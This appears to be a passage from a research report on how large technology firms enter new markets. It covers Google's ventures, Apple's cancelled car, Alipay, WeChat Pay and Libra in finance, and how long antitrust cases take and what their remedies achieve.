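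Google started work on Chrome in about 2006 and released it in September 2008. Its rivals were also free, so price can't explain its success. Chrome ran complex web pages faster than Internet Explorer, and Google advertised it on its own home page. Broadband had also made switching easier, since a download that took a long time over a telephone line in 1997 now took about a minute. By the end of 2009, Chrome had passed Apple's Safari to rank third, with about 5% of browser use. It passed Internet Explorer in 2012.

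### Scale without profit

Android was losing money when it reached scale. In 2012, the judge in Oracle's copyright lawsuit against Google disclosed that Android had lost money in every quarter of 2010. In 2016, an Oracle lawyer told the court that Android had by then brought in $31 billion of revenue and $22 billion of profit. Google asked the court to seal those figures and has never published its own. If the lawyer's figures are right, Android broke even sometime between 2011 and 2015, counting advertising and app sales.

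Chrome has no sales of its own, and Google earns its return on the browser through search. A federal judge found in 2024 that about 20% of American searches came through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, and Google does not have to pay another browser maker to be the default search engine on those copies.

An ordinary venture has to charge customers, which slows adoption, and its losses end when sales outgrow costs. Biggadike's eight-year estimate describes ventures like that. A free product gains users faster, but they add nothing to its own sales. It therefore reaches scale sooner, while its time to profit gets longer or stops being a useful measure.

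Time to scale matters more than time to break-even when forecasting how soon a firm will change an industry. Nokia and BlackBerry lost customers to Android whether or not Android made money. Break-even usually helps show whether an entry will last, but for a product that supports the core business, a better guide is how much that business would lose without it.

A forecaster can ask that question before the launch, but the answer doesn't predict success. Google+ was also free and meant to protect Google's advertising, but it failed.

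### Google+

By 2010 people were spending hours on Facebook, whose pages Google's search engine mostly could not read, and advertisers were following them. Google began building a social network that year and launched Google+ in June 2011. It tied part of its employees' bonuses to the company's success in social products and later required a Google+ account to comment on YouTube.

These measures brought Google+ a large number of users. Google reported 540 million a month in October 2013, but that total included people who had only used a Google+ feature on another Google service. About 300 million had looked at the network itself, which would still have put it among the largest social networks in the world. But people barely used it. comScore estimated that visitors spent about three minutes on Google+ in January 2012, compared with more than seven hours on Facebook. Google admitted in 2018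 that 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds.

Google could not get people's friends to use Google+ just by giving everyone an account. Facebook was also free, so Google+ had no price advantage, and someone who moved alone found little to read. By contrast, a Chrome user loses nothing if friends prefer another browser. Google closed the consumer version of Google+ in April 2019, after finding software flaws that had exposed users' data.

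Google+ does not count as having reached scale, because its user numbers mostly measured the reach of Google's other products. A forecaster using registered accounts in 2013 would have recorded it as a success.

### Google Cloud

Like Amazon, Google started its cloud business with huge data centres and engineers who knew how to run them cheaply. In April 2008 it opened App Engine, a service for running other companies' web programs, and in February 2009 it began charging heavy users. But App Engine at first ran only programs written specially for it in one language. Google did not offer ordinary rented servers to everyone until 2013, seven years after Amazon. It also had few salespeople who knew how to deal with large companies.

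Google passed IBM to rank third in cloud computing around the end of 2018, by Synergy's estimates, nearly ten years after its first cloud sale. Gartner, which used a narrower definition of the market, placed Alibaba ahead of Google until 2023, so the choice of definition moves the date by about five years. The table below uses Synergy's estimate, which was also the source for Azure's date.

Alphabet first published the cloud division's operating results for 2018. They cover office software as well as rented computing, in billions of dollars:

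| Year | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.8 | −4.3 |
| 2019 | 8.9 | −4.6 |
| 2020 | 13.1 | −5.6 |
| 2021 | 19.2 | −3.1 |
| 2022 | 26.3 | −3.0 |
| 2023 | 33.1 | 1.7 |
| 2024 | 43.2 | 6.1 |
| 2025 | 58.7 | 13.9 |

Google Cloud lost about $21 billion in the five years to 2022, and its profits over the next three years roughly offset those losses. Its first annual profit came 14 years after its first sale, much later than Biggadike's estimate.

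Accounting choices helped produce that profit. Alphabet first reported a loss of $480 million for the cloud division in the last quarter of 2022, then revised it to $186 million after changing how it divided costs among its divisions. In January 2023 it also began spreading the cost of servers over six years instead of four, which cut the whole company's depreciation by $3.9 billion that year. Without that change, the cloud division might not have broken even until 2024.

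Accounting matters much less now that demand for AI has increased Google Cloud's revenue and profit. Revenue more than doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion. That quarter's profit equaled more than half of the division's losses from 2018 to 2022.

### Google's own AI chips

Part of the growth now comes from chips that Google first made for itself. In 2013 its engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would need to double its data centres. They designed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip specialised for neural network arithmetic, and had it working in Google's data centres by 2015. In 2017 they reported that it ran Google's trained models 15 to 30 times faster than processors and graphics chips of the same generation.

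Google, like Amazon, was a guaranteed first customer for its own chips, called TPUs. It began renting them out through its cloud in 2018. By 2026, about eleven years after it first used TPUs internally, it was also selling complete TPU systems for customers' own data centres. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, reports that Google has more than 100 significant TPU customers, including AI labs and financial firms, and that sales of the systems contributed meaningfully to the cloud division's growth.

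The count of twenty-six excludes these chips, as it does Amazon's, because sales of whole systems are too new to show how long such a business takes to reach scale. If Google soon ranks among the three largest sellers of AI chips, excluding them will have made past expansion look a little slower than it was.

### Google Fiber

In February 2010 Google announced that it would build its own high-speed internet network, partly because faster connections lead people to use its services more. More than a thousand towns asked to be included. Google took its first orders in Kansas City in July 2012, offering a connection many times faster than cable for $70 a month. In a small door-to-door survey in 2014, the research firm Bernstein found that about three-quarters of homes in the city's better-off neighbourhoods had subscribed.

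Google still had to pay to lay fibre, however popular the service was. Suppose running fibre past a home costs $1,000, and connecting a home that subscribes costs another $800. If 40% of homes subscribe, each customer costs $1,000 ÷ 0.4 + $800, or $3,300. If $30 of the monthly fee remains after running costs, the company recovers its money in just over nine years. If the local cable company responds with a faster service or a lower price and only 20% of homes subscribe, each customer costs $5,800 and recovering the money takes 16 years. Incumbents did respond, and AT&T announced its own high-speed network for Austin on the same day in 2013 that Google announced one there.

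Permits and access to utility poles slowed construction further. Before a new company can hang a cable on a pole, the companies already using the pole may have to move theirs, and each traditionally sent its own crew in turn. Google Fiber said in 2016 that it needed about 88,000 poles in Nashville, that over 44,000 required such work, and that only 33 of those were ready. The city passed an ordinance to let a single crew move everyone's cables at once. AT&T and Comcast, Google's competitors there, sued, and a federal judge struck the rule down in 2017. In Louisville, Google tried to save money by laying cable in very shallow trenches. The cables came loose from the road, and Google left the city in 2019 and paid for repairs.

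By 2016 Alphabet had cut staff at Google Fiber and suspended its plans in several cities, according to TechSpot. Outside estimates from early 2017 put Fiber at under half a million internet customers, while Comcast alone had about 25 million. Fiber may well have ranked among the top three suppliers in Kansas City, but a handful of cities is a much smaller market than the multi-state region where Verizon reached scale in long distance. Fiber therefore does not count as having reached scale.

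In March 2026 the business, now called GFiber, announced that it would merge with the cable company Astound (GFiber, 2026). The investment firm Stonepeak will own most of the combined company, and Alphabet will keep a minority stake. The merger was due to close in the last quarter of the year, subject to approvals, including from California's utilities regulator. The two networks together pass about 7.1 million homes and other locations, according to Fierce Network's *GFiber to merge with Astound after Alphabet sells majority stake*.

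### Waymo

Google started its driverless-car project in January 2009. By late 2010 its cars had completed ten difficult 100-mile routes in California with a person ready to take over, and in 2012 co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to ride in driverless cars within five years. Waymo began charging passengers in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, with a human still behind the wheel in most cars. In October 2020 it opened rides with no human driver to the public there.

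Early demonstrations misled people because rare mistakes seldom show up in them. A car that makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles has about a 90% chance of finishing a 100-mile route without any. At that rate, Waymo's fleet, which drove 6 million miles a week by November 2026 according to FutureSearch, would make 6,000 dangerous mistakes a week. Google took about a decade to get from an impressive demonstration to a safe service, and its dominance in search did not shorten that time.

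Once the technology worked, the service grew quickly:

| Date | Paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "Over half a million" |

Oh (2026) reports that Waymo's weekly rides rose tenfold from May 2024 to March 2026, which means they doubled about every seven months. At that pace Waymo would have passed a million rides a week in October. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) describes a plan to get there by the end of the year. But in mid-November Waymo still described its volume as over half a million.

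*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from figures Waymo must file in California, that rides there fell by 3% between the second and third quarters while miles driven rose by 18%. Nearly 48% of the miles carried no passenger. A temporary halt to motorway driving probably caused part of the summer dip, and September was a record month, at about 357,000 rides a week. Remote staff helped the cars about five times per 1,000 miles, so more driving still requires more people.

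Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). It operates in 15 American cities. If each car kept giving about 125 rides a week, 20,000 cars would provide about 130 million rides a year. Lyft, the second-largest American ride-hailing company, provided more than 900 million in 2025.

Waymo remains far from profitable. Sacra estimated its annualized revenue at $355 million in February 2026, or about $17 a ride at the volume Waymo reported that month. In the third quarter, the Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division includes other ventures, and Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's share of the loss. Waymo raised $16 billion in February at a valuation of $126 billion, but Alphabet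 reportedly supplied $13 billion of the money, so the valuation is weak evidence of what outsiders think Waymo is worth.

Waymo counts as reaching scale in 2019, its first full year of sales, because hardly anyone else was selling the service, as was true of AWS in 2007. It has had few rivals since. Fortune (2024) noted that Cruise, owned by General Motors, had withdrawn its fleet after an accident, and that Amazon's Zoox had not yet opened to passengers. But Waymo's 15 million rides in 2025 were under 2% of Lyft's total, so the 2019 date doesn't show that Waymo mattered to taxi and ride-hailing companies by then.

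### Apple's car

Apple began its car project in about 2014, when it earned most of the smartphone industry's profit, although Samsung sold more phones. Apple never described the project publicly, so its history comes from press reports. Managers disagreed about whether to build a fully driverless car or an electric car with some automation, and the project changed leaders and direction several times. By the end of 2022 Apple planned a car with a steering wheel that could drive itself only on motorways. In early 2024 it reduced the self-driving feature to driver assistance and moved the launch to 2028. It cancelled the car that February, when about 2,000 people were working on it. The New York Times put the total cost at more than $10 billion.

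By comparison, Google spent about $1.1 billion on its own project from 2009 to 2015, according to a court filing. Google had started five years before Apple, but its choice of product may have mattered more. Waymo could start selling taxi rides in one suburb with wide roads and good weather, then add streets as its software improved. Apple needed the technology to work almost everywhere before it could sell anything, because people who buy a car expect it to work wherever they drive.

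Apple also had little beyond its brand, money and design skill to help it sell cars. It could not have bundled a car with an iPhone, and a car with ordinary driver assistance would have competed with Tesla and other carmakers that already had factories. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of Apple's late start, changes of plan and choice of product. In both, though, the company committed money years before anyone could know when the technology would be ready, so the speed of its earlier launches was a poor guide to its progress with cars.

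### The seven entries and their dates

Android's break-even date relies on figures disclosed in court.

| Entry | Commitment | Launch | Scale | Break-even | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | July 2005 | October 2008 | 2010 | 2011–2015, with advertising | None |
| Chrome | About 2006 | September 2008 | 2009, with 5% | Never, as a free product | None |
| Google Cloud | By April 2008 | February 2009 | About 2018 | 2023 | None |
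| Google Fiber | February 2010 | 2012 | Not reached | Unknown | Majority sale agreed March 2026 |
| Google+ | 2010 | June 2011 | Not reached | Never, as a free product | April 2019 |
| Waymo | January 2009 | December 2018 | 2019, in a new market | Not reached | None |
| Apple's car | About 2014 | Never | Not reached | Not reached | February 2024 |

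## Alibaba, Tencent and Facebook: payments and finance

Alibaba, Tencent and Facebook each tried to expand from an online platform into finance. Alibaba and Tencent launched their services long before most of the rules for them existed, and by 2016 they handled about 90% of China's mobile payments outside the banks. Facebook announced a digital currency a year before its planned launch, and regulators stopped it.

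### Alipay

In 2003 Chinese shoppers had little reason to trust online sellers. They did not want to pay before the goods arrived, and sellers did not want to send goods before they were paid. Alibaba's consumer marketplace, Taobao, began holding the payment and releasing it once the buyer confirmed delivery. In 2004 Alibaba turned this service into a separate company, Alipay. Large technology firms usually entered finance through payments, mainly because buyers and sellers on their marketplaces didn't trust each other, according to *Big tech in finance* (2019), a report by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks.

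Alibaba was only loosely a dominant firm at the time. It led online wholesale trade in China, but its Taobao site was still smaller than eBay's Chinese site. Alipay helped Taobao overtake eBay's site, and by 2007 Alipay handled roughly half of the online payments made through non-bank companies.

### Yu'e Bao

Alipay's users often left small sums in their accounts, which earned nothing. In June 2013 Alipay began offering to put this money into Yu'e Bao ("leftover treasure"), a money-market fund, which pools customers' cash and lends it for short periods. The state capped the interest banks could pay ordinary savers, but banks paid each other much more. By pooling small sums, the fund could lend to banks at that higher rate, which its customers could not do individually. At the 3.96% that Yu'e Bao paid in early 2017, 1,000 yuan earned about 40 yuan a year, compared with about 3.5 yuan in a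 typical current account.

China Internet Watch gives the last two of these figures, and the others come from the fund's own reports:

| Date | Assets (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| End of 2013 | 185 |
| End of 2014 | 579 |
| End of 2015 | 621 |
| End of 2016 | 808 |
| March 2017 | 1,140 |

Less than four years after its launch, Yu'e Bao held $165 billion and had passed JPMorgan's $150 billion government fund to become the world's largest money-market fund, Caixin's *Yu’e Bao Becomes World’s Largest Money Market Fund* (2017) reported. But at the end of 2018, all the money-market funds on China's big technology platforms together were equal to only about 1% of the country's bank deposits, BIS calculated.

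Yu'e Bao's growth depended heavily on interest rates. It slowed sharply in 2015, when rates were falling, and sped up when they rose again. PayPal had offered American customers a similar fund but closed it in 2011, after US interest rates fell almost to zero. Yu'e Bao's success therefore owed a lot to the gap between what Chinese banks paid savers and what they paid each other.

### WeChat Pay

Tencent added payments to WeChat, its messaging app, in August 2013. Chinese families give each other cash in red envelopes at the lunar New Year, and in January 2014 Tencent began letting people send these gifts through WeChat. A sender could offer a sum to a group chat, and the app split it at random among the first people to tap. Recipients had to link a bank card to withdraw the money, and could then use the same card to pay for things through WeChat.

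If 1,000 people send money and each leads two friends to link a card and send some too, the fifth round adds 32,000 new senders. If every two senders bring in only one more on average, the campaign dies out. Tencent said that about 8 million people received more than 40 million envelopes over the holiday. WeChat's users were already talking to their friends there, whereas Google+ had failed because people's friends weren't using it.

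The research firms iResearch (for 2014 and 2015) and Analysys (for later years) estimated each company's share of mobile payments outside the banks:

| Year | Alipay | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 82% | 11% |
| 2015 | 68% | 21% |
| 2016 | 54% | 37% |
| 2017 | 54% | 38% |
| 2018 | 54% | 39% |

These estimates include money that friends send each other, which favours Tencent. Tencent rose to second place within about a year of launching WeChat Pay, but it had run an online payment company, Tenpay, since 2005. Microsoft had a similar advantage with Teams.

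### Why the Chinese services grew so fast

The BIS distinguishes two kinds of payment service. Apple Pay and PayPal rely on existing systems such as credit cards, while Alipay and WeChat Pay settled payments on their own systems. The second kind spreads mainly where few people have credit cards. An American with a credit card gains little by paying with a phone, but a Chinese shopper in 2013 often had to carry cash. Small shops could accept the new payments by printing a QR code, without buying a card terminal. Consumer spending through big technology firms' mobile payment services came to 16% of GDP in China and less than 1% in the United States and Britain, according to SUERF's *Big tech in finance and new challenges for public policy*.

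Users still needed a bank account or card to put money into Alipay or WeChat Pay. Debit cards were common in China, so the two services did not have to bring people into the banking system.

Both companies also started with many users. Alibaba had merchants too, and every seller on Taobao had a reason to accept Alipay. Tencent had few merchants of its own but reached scale sooner after launch, so merchants probably mattered less than users. However, Tencent spent heavily on discounts for taxi passengers who paid through WeChat, and people had already learned to pay by phone with Alipay.

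China's early rules were permissive. Alipay operated for about six years before the central bank introduced licences for payment companies in 2010, and it received one in 2011. The central bank suspended barcode payments in shops in March 2014, but the companies kept expanding, and it later accepted these payments. The Bank for International Settlements found that lending by big technology firms had grown faster, relative to other online lending, in countries with lighter financial regulation and more concentrated banking. China fits that pattern, but comparing countries can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of scarce credit cards.

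### Regulation after growth

China tightened its rules only after Alibaba and Tencent had become essential to everyday payments. Payment companies used to earn interest on the balances in customers' accounts. In January 2017 the central bank made them move 20% of those balances into a special account that paid no interest, and it raised the share to 100% in January 2019. At 100%, a company that had been earning 3% interest on 100 billion yuan of customer balances would have lost 3 billion yuan a year.

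From June 2018, payment companies also had to clear payments through a new state-controlled clearing house, which works out what each bank owes the others. They had previously dealt with each bank directly, which gave the largest companies an advantage and made payments hard for officials to track. The central bank and related bodies own 40% of the clearing house, and Alipay and Tencent own 9.6% each.

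Yu'e Bao promised customers instant withdrawals but had lent much of their money to banks for days or weeks. If millions of customers withdrew together, the fund would have to pull money out of banks just when they needed it. Regulators therefore capped instant withdrawals at 10,000 yuan a day in June 2018 and stopped technology firms from covering them with their own cash. The fund had already been limiting purchases since 2017. Its assets fell from 1.69 trillion yuan in March 2018 to 1.45 trillion three months later, the first quarterly fall since 2014 (Liao 2018, *Tianhong's Money Market Fund Yu'e Bao Sloughs Off USD35.36 Billion in Q2*). Falling interest rates probably contributed to the decline.

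The largest intervention concerned Ant Group, which owns Alipay. Alibaba transferred Alipay to a company controlled by its founder, Jack Ma, in 2010 and 2011, but still owns a third of Ant. Ant arranged consumer loans through its app and passed most of the risk to more than 100 partner banks, according to *Ant Group's Quiet Return* (Shi 2026). By mid-2020 it had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of these loans and funded about 2% of them itself, or 34 billion yuan. On 2 November 2020 regulators published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. If the rules had applied to all of Ant's consumer loans, it would have had to fund about 510 billion yuan.

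Ant was about to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong for $37 billion, which would have been the largest stock-market listing ever. On the day the draft rules came out, regulators summoned Ma. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. The exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group* (2020) cited the meeting and a change in financial regulation. The securities regulator had approved the listing only about two weeks earlier (ABS-CBN, *Ant Group to launch $35 billion IPO*).

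Many observers blamed the sudden reversal on a speech on 24 October, three days after the approval, in which Ma criticised Chinese financial regulation. The speech explains the suddenness well, but officials had already begun to tighten the rules. Euromoney's *Are new People's Bank of China rules an anti-Ant thing?* noted that, before Ma spoke, China had ordered non-financial companies with large financial businesses to register as financial holding companies. Regulators would probably have restricted Ant's lending anyway, though perhaps after it had raised the money.

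In December 2020 the central bank accused Ant of exploiting gaps in regulation and shutting out rivals, and told it to return to its origins in payments. Caixin's *PBOC Q&A* (2021) set out a plan the following April that required Ant to separate Alipay from its lending products, bring its financial businesses under a holding company and shrink Yu'e Bao. Ma gave up control of Ant, and in July 2023 regulators fined the company 7.12 billion yuan and said the industry had fixed most of the problems. Shi estimates that Ant's value fell from $280 billion before the planned listing to $79 billion in 2023.

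Alipay nevertheless kept more than a billion users and remained one of China's two main payment services. The intervention sharply limited Ant's lending but came too late to affect how quickly Alipay and Yu'e Bao grew large.

### Libra

Facebook had about 2.4 billion monthly users when it announced Libra in June 2019. Libra was to be a stablecoin, a digital token whose value stays fixed because its issuer holds ordinary money or safe investments to back it. Facebook and more than two dozen partners planned to launch it in 2020, backed by a mixture of major currencies. Facebook already let Americans send each other dollars through its apps, but now it proposed to help create a new currency.

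If every Facebook user had held $100 of Libra, the reserve would have been $240 billion, more than Yu'e Bao held when it became the world's largest money-market fund. At that size, a rush to cash in Libra could have disrupted the markets where the reserve was invested. People in countries with unstable currencies might also have switched to Libra, leaving their central banks with less control over the economy.

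Opposition began the same month, when France asked for a G7 working group on stablecoins. Five days after Facebook's announcement, BIS published its warning that technology firms could quickly become essential to payment systems, with China as its main example. By October, Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe had left the project. That month the G7 finance ministers agreed in the *Chair's Statement on Stablecoins* (2019) that "no global stablecoin project should begin operation" until its sponsors had dealt with the risks. Their working group added that doing so would not guarantee approval, as Finance Magnates' *G7* reported.

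Facebook and its partners redesigned the project around coins tied to single currencies, renamed it Diem and applied for approval in Switzerland. In 2021 they moved the project to the United States and planned a dollar coin. That October, Facebook started a small trial of its digital wallet using another company's coin. In January 2022 the partners sold Diem's technology to the bank Silvergate for $182 million in cash and shares. Silvergate never launched Diem either, and later wrote off $196 million on the purchase, according to Finextra's *Silvergate buries Diem, lays off 200 staff*.

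In *Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey*, Levey (2022) said a senior federal regulator had called Diem the best-designed stablecoin project the government had seen, but that talks with federal regulators had made clear it could not go ahead. Levey had an obvious interest in blaming regulators, and nobody knows whether customers would have wanted Diem. But the timing supports his account, because the project had a working test network and did not end after a failed launch or for lack of money.

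### Permission and capability

All three companies had huge numbers of users, plenty of money and engineers who could build a payment system, so those resources can't explain why Alibaba and Tencent succeeded and Facebook did not. The clearest difference is that the Chinese companies could start before regulators had decided what to do about them. Alipay had been running for 14 years when China changed the clearing rules, whereas Facebook's Libra faced a joint statement from seven governments four months after its announcement.

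The comparison is also imperfect because the products differed. Alipay moved yuan that people already held in Chinese banks, while Libra would have crossed borders and competed with national currencies. China has since blocked a stablecoin too. Ant said in June 2025 that it would apply to issue one in Hong Kong, but it suspended the plan that October after Beijing objected, according to PYMNTS's *Chinese Tech Firms Halt Stablecoin Plans Amid Beijing’s Regulatory Pushback* (2025). The company had once run a payment business for years without a licence, but this time it stopped before launching. Regulators may have become quicker to act, or they may fear stablecoins more than payment apps, and Ant's case fits both explanations.

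Permission to enter a market doesn't guarantee success, particularly if it comes late. WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, began testing payments in India in 2018, but the operator of the national payment network restricted it to a small trial until November 2020 and capped its number of users until the end of 2024. By then PhonePe and Google Pay handled more than 80% of the network's payments, and WhatsApp handled less than 1%. Verizon and SBC also had to wait for permission to sell long-distance service, but they entered a mature market and quickly won customers.

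A forecast for a regulated industry should therefore estimate the chance of permission separately from the chance of success once a firm has it. A firm with a 30% chance of getting permission within five years, and an 80% chance of reaching scale if it does, has a 24% chance overall. A forecast based only on the firm's technology and customers might have been 80%.

### The three entries and their dates

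Alipay and Yu'e Bao count as one entry because both were part of Alibaba's move into finance. Alibaba's break-even date is for Ant as a whole, whose 2020 prospectus showed a profit in 2017, the earliest year it covered. Facebook's commitment date is when it set up the team that designed Libra.

| Entry | Commitment | Launch | Scale | Break-even | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, payments and savings | 2003 | 2004 | By 2007 | By 2017 | None |
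| Tencent, WeChat Pay | By 2013 | August 2013 | 2014 | Unknown | None |
| Facebook, Libra | May 2018 | Never | Not reached | Not reached | January 2022 |

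## How long antitrust action takes and what it changes

Regulators stopped Libra before anyone could use it. Antitrust cases usually come later, because the authorities have to prove that a firm has already harmed competition. In the United States, the government files a complaint, and a judge decides whether the firm broke the law and, if so, holds a separate hearing on the remedy, the changes the firm has to make. A lawsuit may make a firm more cautious, but the firm can usually carry on as before until there is a remedy.

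### Eight cases

The table lists seven American cases and one European case, Google Shopping, in which the European Commission accused Google of placing its own price-comparison service above rival services in search results.

| Case | Conduct | Complaint | Judgment | Remedy | Years from complaint to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, computers | 1960s | January 1969 | None; government dropped the case in January 1982 | None | – |
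| Microsoft, browsers | From 1995 | May 1998 | April 2000; partly upheld June 2001 | November 2002 | 4.5 |
| Google Shopping (EU) | From 2008 | November 2010 | June 2017 | September 2017 | 6.8 |
| Google, search | From the mid-2000s | October 2020 | August 2024 | September 2025 | 4.9 |
| Google, advertising technology | From about 2009 | January 2023 | April 2025 | September 2026 | 3.6 |
| Meta, social networks | 2012 and 2014 | December 2020 | November 2025, for Meta | None | – |
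| Amazon, online retail | 2010s | September 2023 | Trial due March 2027 | Pending | – |
| Apple, smartphones | From about 2010 | March 2024 | Not yet tried | Pending | – |

In the four cases that produced a remedy, the median time from complaint to remedy was 4.7 years. That figure has survivorship bias because it excludes cases the government lost or abandoned. If IBM and Meta are counted as cases in which a remedy never came, the median for the six decided cases is about six years, midway between 4.9 and 6.8. The Amazon and Apple cases are still undecided after 3.2 and 2.7 years, respectively.

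The median also depends on which dates are used. The table counts Google Shopping from the day the Commission opened formal proceedings, and Microsoft until a court approved its settlement with the Justice Department. If Google Shopping is instead counted from April 2015, when the Commission sent Google formal charges, and Microsoft until it settled, a year before the court's approval, the median for the four cases falls to about three and a half years.

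Complaints also come well after the conduct. Internet Explorer was already the second most popular browser more than a year before the government sued Microsoft, and nearly six years before the remedy. Teams was already larger than Slack when Slack complained to the European Commission in July 2020, and Microsoft's binding promise to sell Office without Teams came in September 2025.

### Where the American cases stand

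Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally kept its search monopoly by paying for default placement on phones and browsers. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026). The government wanted Mehta to ban the payments and order the sale of Chrome. Mehta refused both, partly because AI products had begun to compete with search, but barred exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. Both sides appealed and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are still arguing over what the existing order requires (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

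The second Google case concerns the tools that web publishers use to sell advertising space. Google owns AdX, a leading exchange where advertisers bid for that space, and DFP, the software publishers use to manage it. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in 2025 that Google had forced publishers who wanted AdX to use DFP too. In September 2026 she declined to order Google to sell either product. Google must instead connect both to Prebid, an open-source bidding system, let AdX bid through rival publisher software, and stop favouring itself in auctions, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026).

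The department calls the order a significant victory, while Vaheesan, whose employer had filed a brief in favour of a breakup, thinks it leaves Google's power intact. Its effect will depend on whether publishers move to rival tools. The American agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

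In the third case, against Meta, the FTC argued that the company, then called Facebook, had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to remove competitors. The judge ruled that the FTC had to prove Meta was a monopolist at the time of the trial, and that it wasn't one, because by then people spent much of their time on TikTok and YouTube. TikTok did not exist when Facebook bought Instagram, so the delay may have decided the case. In October 2026 the FTC was still asking an appeals court to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

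The FTC accuses Amazon of punishing merchants who charge less elsewhere and of making them use its delivery service to qualify for Prime. At the end of November, the trial was still set for 29 March 2027 (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*), though Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether delays in a related California case should postpone the trial. The Justice Department accuses Apple of making it hard for iPhone users to switch. Apple made several settlement offers in 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Apple is in early settlement talks with the DOJ over its iPhone case*), but in October the two sides were still arguing about documents.

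### Did the remedies work?

The government spent thirteen years on its case against IBM and dropped it without a judgment. By then, makers of smaller computers had weakened IBM's position. The lawsuit may have contributed to IBM's decision in 1969 to begin pricing its software separately from its machines, which gave independent software companies a market. IBM also had business reasons for the change, so historians disagree about how much the case influenced the decision.

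Microsoft's settlement required it to let computer makers promote rival software and to disclose technical information that rivals needed to work with Windows. The settlement did not help Netscape, which had already lost the browser market to Microsoft.

Some antitrust scholars argue that the case mattered indirectly. Microsoft controlled the browser that nearly everyone used to reach Google and could have blocked or degraded Google's search engine, but on this view it did not dare to while under court supervision. The argument is plausible, but nobody can observe what Microsoft would have done without the case. Microsoft made its own search engine the default in Internet Explorer and still lost share, so Google might have survived harsher treatment.

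The timing of product launches casts doubt on a 2019 claim by Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that the lawsuit was bad for the company and that without the distraction most people would now be using its phone software instead of Android. The first Android phone went on sale in 2008, almost six years after the court approved the settlement, and Microsoft had been selling phone software throughout. Microsoft also approved and launched the Xbox while the case was under way, and began building a search engine soon afterwards. These dates do not show that the lawsuit slowed Microsoft's expansion, though it may have.

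In 2003 the economists Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston reviewed the research on famous monopoly cases, including those against Standard Oil and the aluminium maker Alcoa, and found little evidence that the remedies had helped consumers. They blamed the difficulty of designing remedies that work and the length of the cases, during which markets changed. They accepted that long-distance prices fell after the breakup of AT&T, but thought the telephone regulator could have achieved the same result by opening the network to competitors.

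The economist Jonathan Baker replied in the same journal that their method missed the main benefit, which is deterrence. A list of cases doesn't include companies that decided not to fix prices because others had gone to prison for it. Baker pointed to periods when governments relaxed the rules and companies promptly formed cartels. That is good evidence for banning cartels but weaker evidence about monopoly cases, where the line between tough competition and illegal conduct is much less clear.

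The patents AT&T had to license in 1956 are a stronger counterexample, because inventors outside telecommunications built on them. Crandall and Winston mostly looked for lower prices in the affected industry, so they would have missed gains elsewhere.

The Google Shopping case is closer to what Crandall and Winston described. Google paid a €2.42 billion fine and let rival comparison sites bid for places in its shopping boxes. Many rivals said the bidding made them pay Google for visitors they should have received for free. By the time the final appeal ended in September 2024, the Commission had opened a new investigation, under a different law, into whether Google still favoured its own services in search results.

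### Merger review

Merger review lets antitrust agencies intervene before a firm grows through an acquisition. Under American law, companies planning a large purchase must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. If the agencies ask for more information, the review typically takes about a year. The agencies can then sue to stop the deal while the target is still independent.

The strongest objection is that merger review requires predicting how a business that may still be small will develop. The FTC reviewed Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and allowed it, then sued over it eight years later. Blocking every similar deal would also stop many harmless ones and make it harder for founders to sell their companies.

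Merger review also applies only to purchases, and just four of the twenty-six entries began with an acquisition or launched through one: AT&T's in film and television, Verizon's in online media, Android, and Amazon's in health care. Firms can also gain a company's technology and staff without buying it. In 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hire its chief executive and other key staff. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) describes such deals as a way to escape merger review.

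### Structural separation

In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying across state lines any goods they had produced or owned, apart from timber and supplies for their own use. Some railways owned coal mines and could ruin independent mines by charging them more or giving them fewer wagons. The rule, known as the commodities clause, meant that a railway had no coal of its own to favour.

Railways could easily evade the clause at first by moving their mines into separate companies, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1909 that a railway could still carry coal from a company in which it only owned shares. Banking law closed a similar gap by restricting banks' owners too. A 1956 act, which Congress later extended, generally bars a company that owns an ordinary American bank from running a non-financial business, so Amazon could not buy one without giving up retailing.

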